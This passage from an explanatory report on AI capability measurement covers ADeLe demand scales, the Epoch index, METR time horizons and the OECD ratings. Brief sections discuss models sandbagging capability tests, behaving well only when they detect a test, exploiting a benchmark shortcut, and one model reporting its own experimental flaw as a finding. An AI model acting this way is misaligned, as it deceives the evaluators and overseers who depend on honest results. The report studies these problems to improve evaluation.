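where *a* is the model's ability and *s* is how steeply its success falls as the demand rises. When the demand equals the ability, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 50%.

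Suppose an invented model has an ability of 3.5 in self-assessment and a steepness of 1.5. At level 3 the exponent is 1.5 × (3 − 3.5) = −0.75. Since e^(−0.75) is about 0.47, the chance of success is 1/1.47, or 68%. The same calculation gives the other levels:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 98% | 90% | 68% | 32% | 10% |

In practice the researchers work backwards from the success rates to find the ability and steepness that fit them best.

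An ability score has an advantage over a percentage of correct answers, because it doesn't change when someone makes the test harder. The invented model, which has an ability of 3.5, should get about 70% right on a test with 40 questions at level 2, 40 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. It should get about 49% right on a harder test with 10, 30 and 60 questions at those levels.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real data. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of 3,785 science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If they had included each level 5 question 500 times, the percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3 because each level with enough questions has the same weight in the fit.

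Most questions make several demands at once, so the researchers leave out those in which another demand is higher than the one they are measuring. For example, a question may need level 2 self-assessment and level 4 chemistry. If a model fails it, the chemistry is more likely to be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about self-assessment.

### Forecasting success on new questions

Comparing a model's 18 abilities with a question's 18 demands gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. A model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in self-assessment will probably fail a question that demands 1 in logic and 4 in self-assessment. The comparison also suggests why the model would fail, which a percentage score can't show.

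To improve the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each model. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from the 19 numbers for each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek and compared this assessor with two others that work from the question's text. One uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The other is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that they trained to predict success. The figures mean the same as in Jiang Chen's results and are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

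| Questions in the forecast | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor that uses demand levels predicts success no better than the trained Llama model, though it needs far less computing once GPT-4o has graded the questions. It predicts better on unfamiliar tasks, which matter more to anyone deciding whether to use a system for something new. On new benchmarks, its stated chances of success were also closer to the actual rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

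The word embeddings are a weak baseline, since the method averages the words of a question and ignores their order. The advantage over the trained Llama model is modest. A figure of 0.747 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the assessor would rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

A bigger concern is that the forecasts were worst for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, which work through problems step by step and are the kind people now use most. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that too few questions were hard enough to make the reasoning models fail. That is plausible, and they could test it by adding harder questions.

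### Two ways of rating metacognition

ADeLe covers the same three metacognitive demands as the OECD's indicator but scores each separately. The 15 models differed little in how their success fell as questions demanded more self-assessment, and the typical ability was between 3 and 4. In identifying relevant information, however, reasoning models still had some success at the highest levels, while the others generally reached their limit at around level 4. A single metacognition score would hide this difference. Jiang Chen had found something similar in the prototype, where three separate grades predicted the success of an older family of Google models better than the combined grade did (0.74 against 0.64). The OECD nevertheless published a combined scale.

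ADeLe and the OECD's scale describe their levels differently and set different standards for reaching them, so an ability of 3 to 4 on ADeLe doesn't mean level 3 or 4 on the OECD's scale. ADeLe's ability is the point at which a model succeeds half the time, whereas the OECD requires robust and reliable performance. The invented model above is at level 2 if "reliable" means succeeding 90% of the time, and at level 3 if it means about two-thirds of the time, the success rate that PIAAC uses to match adults with questions.

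The OECD could settle this by choosing and publishing a success rate. It would also need questions graded using the OECD's own level descriptions, including some at level 5. Officials could keep the same five levels, and anyone with access to a model could check the model's rating. The rubrics and the choice of success rate would still involve some judgement, but the OECD would have to make those choices publicly and only once.

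### Objections to the method

GPT-4o had an unusually large role in the study. It graded the demands, helped remove faulty questions, marked the answers with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. It was also the most predictable of the 15 on familiar tasks. This may mean little, since Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable. But the researchers had dropped about 12% of the questions because the two markers didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, and this may have removed some of its least predictable results.

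Zhou and colleagues reply that demand levels have no true value for GPT-4o to get wrong, and that human raters aren't a gold standard either. They add that a model's ratings are easy to reproduce, and that the ratings are worth using because they predict success. The last argument is the strongest, but it shows only that the ratings contain information about what makes questions hard for AI, not that the ratings for critical thinking measure critical thinking. Jiang Chen's comparison with a plain rating of general difficulty was a good test of this, but none of the three assessors in the main comparison uses such a rating.

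This worry is greater because the scales overlap. In the prototype, GPT-4's grades for the three metacognitive demands correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.88. In ADeLe most correlations are lower, but two are above 0.8, and the scale for learning and abstraction is closely related to those for metacognition and logic. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set. They still treat two demands as distinct if someone could write a question with a lot of one and little of the other, even if existing benchmarks rarely contain one. Hernández-Orallo used much the same rule for his 14 abilities. But measuring two related abilities separately requires such questions, and until they exist, a model's scores for both will come largely from the same answers.

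It is also doubtful that the levels are evenly spaced. Zhou and colleagues want a ratio scale, like length in metres, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. As a rule of thumb, they wanted questions that about one person in 10 could answer at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. They took this pattern from statistics on educational attainment, including the OECD's, and extended it from knowledge to the other scales. The spacing of the levels therefore depends on people, although a model's score doesn't depend on other models.

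One of Zhou and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be a level 4 question for modelling other minds, which by their rule only about one person in 1,000 could answer, but most children can answer it by age five.

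The mathematics doesn't establish a ratio scale either. Zhou and colleagues write that doubling the demand should halve the logarithm of the odds of success (the log odds). But on a logistic curve, the log odds fall by the same amount with each step up in level. The invented model's log odds are 3.75 at level 1, 2.25 at level 2 and −0.75 at level 4, so doubling the level doesn't halve them. If the curve fits, these equal steps are enough for comparing models, but they don't justify saying that one task is twice as demanding as another, or that one model is twice as able.

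The scales also have a practical ceiling. The set has very few good questions above level 5, and o1 got 84% of the whole set right. When a model still succeeds often at level 5, the data don't show where its success would fall to half. To fit the curve, the researchers assume that every model fails completely at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the real results together. This is a sensible way to make the curve fall, but the strongest models' ability scores depend heavily on it.

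Their remedy is to add harder questions and a second rubric that divides everything now graded 5+ into levels from 5 to 10. Older models would keep roughly the same scores, since they would fail nearly all the new questions. The researchers suggest taking some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but models have improved so much on it since early 2025 that these may not stay hard enough for long. Checking the new grades will also be difficult, because by the rule of thumb only one person in a million could answer a level 7 question, and the human raters already struggled with some questions outside their expertise.

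### Extending the method

Other researchers have started to use the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, again with GPT-4o as the annotator, to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run. Zhou and colleagues had already reduced their own set to 6,179 questions and got nearly the same ability profiles. Such reuse shows that the rubrics are practical. A stronger test of the method would be for a separate team to grade new questions with a different annotator and then forecast the results of a reasoning model from 2026.

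Some of the researchers also want to measure propensities, or what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this extension particularly promising for AI safety. The scales would need a different design, because more of a propensity isn't always better and a system can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

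The OECD could most easily apply the method to problem solving, metacognition and parts of language and knowledge, where many written questions have a definite answer. ADeLe excludes tasks with several valid answers or long written responses, which rules out most creative work. It has no questions with images or robots, so it can't supply ratings for vision, manipulation or robotic intelligence. Its results for social reasoning are based on only about 300 questions, none of which involves a real conversation.

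Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a further risk in publishing the rubrics. A developer that wanted a model to seem less capable could use them to choose which questions it should fail, so that its mistakes looked believable. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could train the model to recognise demanding questions of any kind. Developers would have a reason to try this if a government imposed stricter rules on models with high ability scores.

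## What do benchmark-based measures tell a policymaker, and where do they fail?

Measures built from benchmark scores show fairly well which AI models are ahead and how fast the best ones are improving. They are much less useful to a ministry that wants to know what a model could do in a tax office or a care home. ADeLe is meant to address this by grading what each question demands. The better-known measures instead infer a test's difficulty from how well models or people do on it.

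### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose a group of models scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one. The new one must be harder, and a model tested only on the new one that also scores 20% is probably about as good as that group. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even though few benchmarks stay useful for that long.

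The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI expects a score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise once capability passes difficulty. As in ADeLe, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's only data are the scores, and its software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

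Epoch's scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The scale has no meaningful zero, so this score does not mean that Fable 5.2 is a third more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

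The practical meaning of five points depends on the test. The table shows expected scores on two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML contains unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI contains abstract visual puzzles. The figures for 140 and 150 are Epoch's, and the others follow from the formula.

| Benchmark | Slope | Model at 140 | Model at 150 | GPT-6 Astra (169) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
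|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | over 99% | over 99% |

The two leading models, Astra and Fable 5.2, look identical on ARC-AGI. On a new benchmark with a difficulty of 169, Astra would score 50%, while Fable 5.2 would score about 60% if its slope were like WeirdML's and 74% if it were like ARC-AGI's.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110, though other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. When the index was new, five points roughly matched one doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, according to METR's measure. Epoch doesn't claim that this relationship holds for today's models. If it did hold, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean tasks nearly 30 times as long.

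Small gaps between models may also be noise. Since November 2026, Epoch has calculated the probability that one model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. An official could reasonably treat Astra and Opus 5.5 as equally capable.

The index is most useful for measuring how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. No single benchmark could easily have shown this, because either the earliest models would have scored near zero or the latest near 100%. But the index doesn't show which abilities improved, though Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A highly specialised model can also get a low general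 score while being very good at its own job.

### Time horizons and the AI Index

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports its results in familiar units of time. It records how long people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

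Half the time is a low standard for most work. METR (2026) gives a formula for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 1. Its horizon is 3 hours at 80% success, 80 minutes at 90% and about 7 minutes at 99%. A newspaper would probably print the 12 hours, but an office that can't check every piece of work should look at the 7 minutes.

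The hours are also easy to misread. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee might need much less. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar growth in other fields but different horizons, so no single number of hours applies to AI as a whole.

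METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon in its original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, probably because recent models have improved faster.

Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

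METR updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

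Stanford's AI Index is an annual report that gathers benchmark results and much other data about AI without reducing a model's abilities to one number. It is a useful reference, but readers have to interpret the scores themselves. The 2025 edition, which the OECD quotes, calls for "more rigorous and comprehensive evaluations" of what AI can do.

### Human abilities as the frame, test results as the content

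*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Like the OECD, it starts from a list of human abilities, but it uses test results to assess AI on them. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks had rated AI on numeracy for the OECD in 2022, and one of his 32 co-authors, Jaan Tallinn, gives Cambridge's CSER as his affiliation.

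The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades from patterns in people's test scores. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10%.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing a text | 6% | 10% |
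| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new things | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
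| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which is a serious handicap for an assistant meant to learn an office's routines. A system that could not store new memories but got full marks for everything else would still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by reserving the term AGI for a score of 100%.

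They chose equal weights to favour breadth, so speed counts as much as reasoning. Hernández-Orallo and Vold had left speed out of their 14 abilities. Hernández-Orallo's 2021 objection to lists of this kind also applies here, since a machine may have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people.

The scores also involve more judgement than the percentages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, with no fixed dataset or automatic marking. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition usable when a particular benchmark becomes obsolete, but two assessors could give the same model different totals.

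Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, a standard that is clearer to a ministry than the OECD's top level, which no person could reach. But they leave out physical skills and don't claim to predict automation.

### Saturation, contamination and models that notice a test

In early 2025, the best model tested in the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam answered 8% of the exam's questions correctly. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools can't account for most of the rise.

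Models have come even closer to the maximum score on other tests. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on a revised version, as The Decoder reports in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, as well as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A better model could hardly score higher, so these tests can no longer show whether progress is continuing.

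Combining benchmarks delays this problem but does not remove it. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, so Epoch must keep finding tests that the best models still fail. METR had the same problem before its November update. It had few long tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of them, so the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra notes.

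A high score may also come from contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions or something close to them. OpenAI had this concern when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Fresh questions are the best remedy, but they make new results harder to compare with older results.

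Developers can also train a model on the kinds of question in a benchmark without using the questions themselves. Epoch AI says this can make its index overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that the test's makers didn't anticipate. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra found a way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

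Recent models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. This hardly matters for mathematics problems, because detecting a test doesn't help a model find the answer, but it matters a great deal for tests of honesty or caution, since a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. No index can correct for this using scores alone, and the same problem would mislead experts who base their ratings on published results.

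### Weak human baselines and missing abilities

The Epoch index illustrates the OECD's complaint that benchmark scores mean little to people outside AI. Its two fixed points are both AI models, so an official can't tell from Fable 5.2's score of 174 whether it is better than a trainee accountant. Adding people to the scale would be difficult because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. A person would score very high on those tests and very low on others, and no single position on the scale would describe both results.

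METR's measure does have a human baseline, but an uncertain one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so the time is an estimate. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the baseline times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28 hours.

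The doubling time is much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, since an error that affects all models in the same way cancels out when they are compared. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

Limited coverage is a bigger problem. A shortage of tests for social interaction and creativity limited the OECD's ratings, and it affects these measures too. METR's tasks are mostly for programmers. *A Definition of AGI* gives on-the-spot reasoning 10% of the total score, and understanding other people's minds is only one of its five parts. A ministry planning for nurses, teachers or electricians will learn very little from any of these measures about much of the work those people do.

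### High scores and unfinished work

Even in office work, the models with the best scores often fall short. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave AI models its employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But these may have been the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so the figure doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the tasks.

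In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. Most benchmarks would miss such an error, because they set the question in advance and mark only the answer. The verdict is the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard.

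The Remote Labor Index sets a similar standard for freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the benchmark came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a sixfold rise, but more than four in five projects still fall below the standard.

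Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well AI does useful work. Test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often want to compare new AI with earlier AI rather than with people. Developers also train their systems to do well on the tests. The measures that avoid these problems have had to return to human judges, so tests that are closer to real work rely more on expert judgement. But unlike the OECD's PIAAC raters, these judges can see a finished piece of work.

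### A Cambridge critique

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), John Burden calls the current state of AI evaluation dangerously flawed. He wrote the paper at Cambridge, where he was affiliated with both CFI and CSER. His main distinction is between evaluating performance, or how well a system does on a particular test, and evaluating capability, or what about the system explains the result. He draws on earlier work by Ryan Burnell and others. Burnell has since co-written a cognitive framework for Google, published in 2026.

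Burden's running example is a set of mazes. A tester interested in performance reports that a system solved 80% of them. This probably makes it better than a system that solved 50%, but if all the mazes were tiny, neither system is good at solving mazes. Two systems that both score 99% may also differ a lot, because the test has no mazes hard enough to separate them. A tester interested in capability reports the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, which would not change if someone added a hundred easy mazes to the test.

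He argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Universities use entrance exams to predict how applicants will do later, and governments should want the same from tests of AI. General-purpose systems make this harder because users can combine tasks however they like, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. Nobody can test all the combinations, and the number of tests needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

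Burden thinks evaluators should borrow methods from the sciences that study human and animal minds. Like Hernández-Orallo in 2021, he warns that a test made for one group may not be valid for another.

The Epoch index partly addresses this critique because it estimates an underlying capability, so a model doesn't lose points for taking harder tests. But Epoch infers difficulty from the scores, so the index doesn't connect a model's capability to any feature of a task. An official can use it to predict a model's score on a known benchmark, but not to work out whether a model scoring 174 could manage a new task, such as handling asylum applications. METR's measure is closer to Burden's largest maze because people can estimate a task's length in advance, though length is a crude proxy for everything that makes work difficult.

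Burden's standard applies equally to the OECD's levels. They describe capabilities, as he wants, but the OECD validated them through peer review and didn't check whether a system's level predicts how well the system does on new tasks.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can find mistakes in benchmark-based measures more easily than in expert ratings. Fithian and ErnestScribbler don't work on METR's measure, but both could recalculate its results, and ErnestScribbler published the code. METR also found, explained and corrected its own mistake, a penalty that its curve-fitting method wrongly included until March 2026. Nobody could resolve the contradictions in the OECD's numeracy ratings by recalculating, because the ratings were the only evidence.

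Benchmark-based measures are also much faster than the OECD's ratings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch reported its place on the index two days later. The OECD's ratings were already about seven months old when it published them. A benchmark can now go from under 10% to nearly solved within a year, so a rating that old can be wrong by the time anyone reads it.

Reproducing a score isn't always possible. Some scores come from the companies that sell the models, which may choose the most flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which also publish results that are unfavorable to the developer.

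Checking a score also doesn't help much if the test itself is bad. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that people often design benchmarks without a formal idea of validity or reliability. Epoch started auditing benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one early batch of eight, Epoch verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four.

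## How well have the 2024 ratings held up as AI advanced?

At least one of the November 2024 ratings, and probably more than one, is now too low. Language models have clearly passed level 2 on problem solving and have probably reached level 4 on language. Their metacognition seems to have improved too, though it is unclear by how much. There is too little comparable evidence on robots to tell whether their ratings still hold. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 but doesn't seem to have published it.

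### The next levels up

Each level in the OECD's full scales combines several demands, and AI may meet some of them years before others. The table lists the main demands from the levels above the 2024 ratings, with a verdict on each based on results from 2025 and 2026.

| Scale and level | Demand | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language 4 | Interprets context and analyses complex subjects | Met |
| Language 4 | Handles all modalities, such as text, speech and video | Partly met |
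| Language 4 | Supports many languages, including some with little text to train on | Cannot be judged |
| Language 4 | Learns continuously, so that new versions need no major redesign | Cannot be judged |
| Language 5 | Learns throughout its life, without separate rounds of training | Not met in 2025 tests |
| Problem solving 3 | Solves problems described in everyday language | Met |
| Problem solving 3 | Reasons about what people think and intend | Cannot be judged |
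| Problem solving 4 | Solves some professional problems | Partly met |
| Problem solving 4 | Finds the problem in a complex social situation | Cannot be judged |
| Metacognition 3 | Evaluates its own knowledge when some of the ideas are unfamiliar | Partly met |
| Metacognition 4 | Has well-judged confidence in unfamiliar fields | Cannot be judged |
| Metacognition 5 | Manages long tasks, including when to delegate or give up | Partly met |
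| Manipulation 3 | Sets a table and handles delicate materials | Cannot be judged |
| Manipulation 4 | Unloads a dishwasher | Cannot be judged |
| Robotic intelligence 3 | Copes with changing conditions and unknown objects | Partly met |

The best evidence on language comes from long, open-ended questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business-school case studies and compared their answers with solutions that experts had written for instructors. The leading models did well, and there were few questions that none of them could answer. Answering such questions well requires following context and analysing a complex subject.

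The rest of level 4 is harder to check. In Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 assessment, GPT-5 did much worse on vision and hearing than on reading and writing, so it was still well short of "all modalities". The OECD doesn't say how many of the less common languages a system must support, or how well. Outsiders also can't tell whether a new version needed a major redesign, since the leading companies keep most details of their models secret. Level 4 is therefore a reasonable guess based on the models' language abilities, but it doesn't follow strictly from the OECD's description.

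The clearest gap is at level 5. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists this as a weakness of current models, but it seems to rely on the same assessment.

### Problems that someone else has written down

The business cases are also good evidence for level 3 on problem solving, because each case describes a company's situation in ordinary prose and the model has to work out how to analyse it. Individual models are still uneven, and each fails on questions that another can answer. Choosing the best model for each question would give a combined score well above that of any single model.

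The levels on this scale rise mainly with how messy a problem is when it reaches the system, and much less with how hard it is to solve. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Going by the OECD's descriptions, this was a level 2 problem, since level 2 covers mathematical problems "described using conventional domain abstractions". AI could therefore go from solving textbook exercises to settling a question that had been open for 80 years without its rating changing.

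The OECD partly anticipates this, since it accepts that AI can be superhuman at the bottom levels and says future versions of its scales may cover abilities people don't have. But the scales are also inconsistent, because scientific research is a level 5 task on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory.

Current models do worse on practical decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six of them on 413 questions of the kind European executives face, and human experts spent more than 4,000 hours on the evaluation. An answer needed only 60% of the points on a checklist and three out of five for overall quality to count as solving a question. The best models solved about half the questions, while human experts solved over 90%. Better models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller.

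This doesn't necessarily contradict the good results on business cases, where a model could get a lot of partial credit for an answer that would have failed a stricter test of completeness.

In both tests, however, someone had already written the problem down, so even a perfect score on both would not show that a model can notice problems itself, which is a central demand of level 4. The business cases also left out asking for clarification, gathering information, negotiating and being accountable for the result.

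### Confidence and long tasks

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of are right. There is little recent evidence on how well calibrated the latest models are. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives an example of poor calibration. GPT-5.4, which could search the web, was asked whether any system would score above 90% on a test of code editing by June 2025. It found scores of about 85% and answered yes because it reasoned that progress was rapid, though it had no evidence that any system had reached 90%.

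This is one mistake from an error analysis, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. GPT-5.4 had also written that a score above 90% was "more likely than not", and the question's format turned that fairly modest claim into a flat yes. The same study also found that some models' longer answers scored higher for technical detail than for matching the scientists' approach, so they can sound better informed than they are.

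Software agents provide indirect evidence about the top of the scale. Cotra estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. An agent can hardly finish tasks that long without checking its progress and changing its plan when something fails, and both are part of metacognition. But an agent can also finish a task and be wrong about the result. In Epoch's tests on office work, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for an important finding. "Partly met" therefore seems fair for level 5. The evidence for level 4 is too thin for a verdict, but AI doesn't have to reach the levels in order.

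### Robots

The 2024 ratings put robots at level 2 for both manipulation and robotic intelligence. It isn't possible to tell whether they have since reached level 3 for manipulation, largely because, as the World Economic Forum noted, robotics has no shared measure of dexterity. A video of a robot unloading a dishwasher would show only that it had done so once, in that kitchen. The OECD's level 4 requires robots to cope with clutter, partly hidden objects and time limits, and someone would have to test them in many kitchens to show that they had reached it.

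Progress may have been slower here than in language. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) write that the ability to perceive and act in visually complex, natural surroundings remains fragile even in systems that otherwise look highly capable. But this is a general remark, not a test of the latest robots.

### Out of date, or too low from the start?

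Ratings that were already too low in 2024 are more worrying than ratings that were right then but are now outdated. Outdated ratings only need an update, but the method that produced the low ratings could repeat the error in the next edition.

The language rating belongs in the first group. Level 3 was a fair description of GPT-4o, and models have since improved. If anything, the experts were a little strict. They placed GPT-4o on the threshold of level 3, partly because it couldn't learn during use, but the full description of level 3 doesn't require that. It mentions only fine-tuning and similar adjustments by developers, which the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* lists among the strengths of language models.

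Language models' low rating for problem solving looks like a mistake from the start. In a June 2025 blog post, the OECD's team wrote that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests like PISA, and even graduate students on the GRE, an American admissions test. In the same post, they rated language models at level 1. Yet the OECD compares level 3 problems to the word problems on standardised human tests, which are common in both PISA and the GRE.

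Other results from the time support the same conclusion. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that by late 2024 the best language models scored around 90% on MMLU, a test covering subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on some graduate-level and professional exams.

The OECD defends its rating by arguing that the models were brittle and that a level requires reliable performance. Romero and colleagues also cite studies in which models that did well on academic tests did worse on realistic tasks, and in which an apparent success at understanding other minds did not hold up under closer testing. Such brittleness could justify withholding level 3, but it is much harder to see how it justifies level 1, where the problems are also like exam questions and are already specified.

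The metacognition rating was probably too low as well, because it was based on outdated models. The OECD's fuller account describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the state of the art, but by November 2024 GPT-4 was 20 months old and OpenAI had already released a preview of o1. Zhou and colleagues later found that reasoning models like o1 could identify relevant information at levels of demand where other models generally failed.

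AI studies often test models that trail the best ones available. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, measures this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index but cautions against using the gap to predict how a model would do on a specific task. There is therefore no simple way to correct the metacognition rating for the age of the models.

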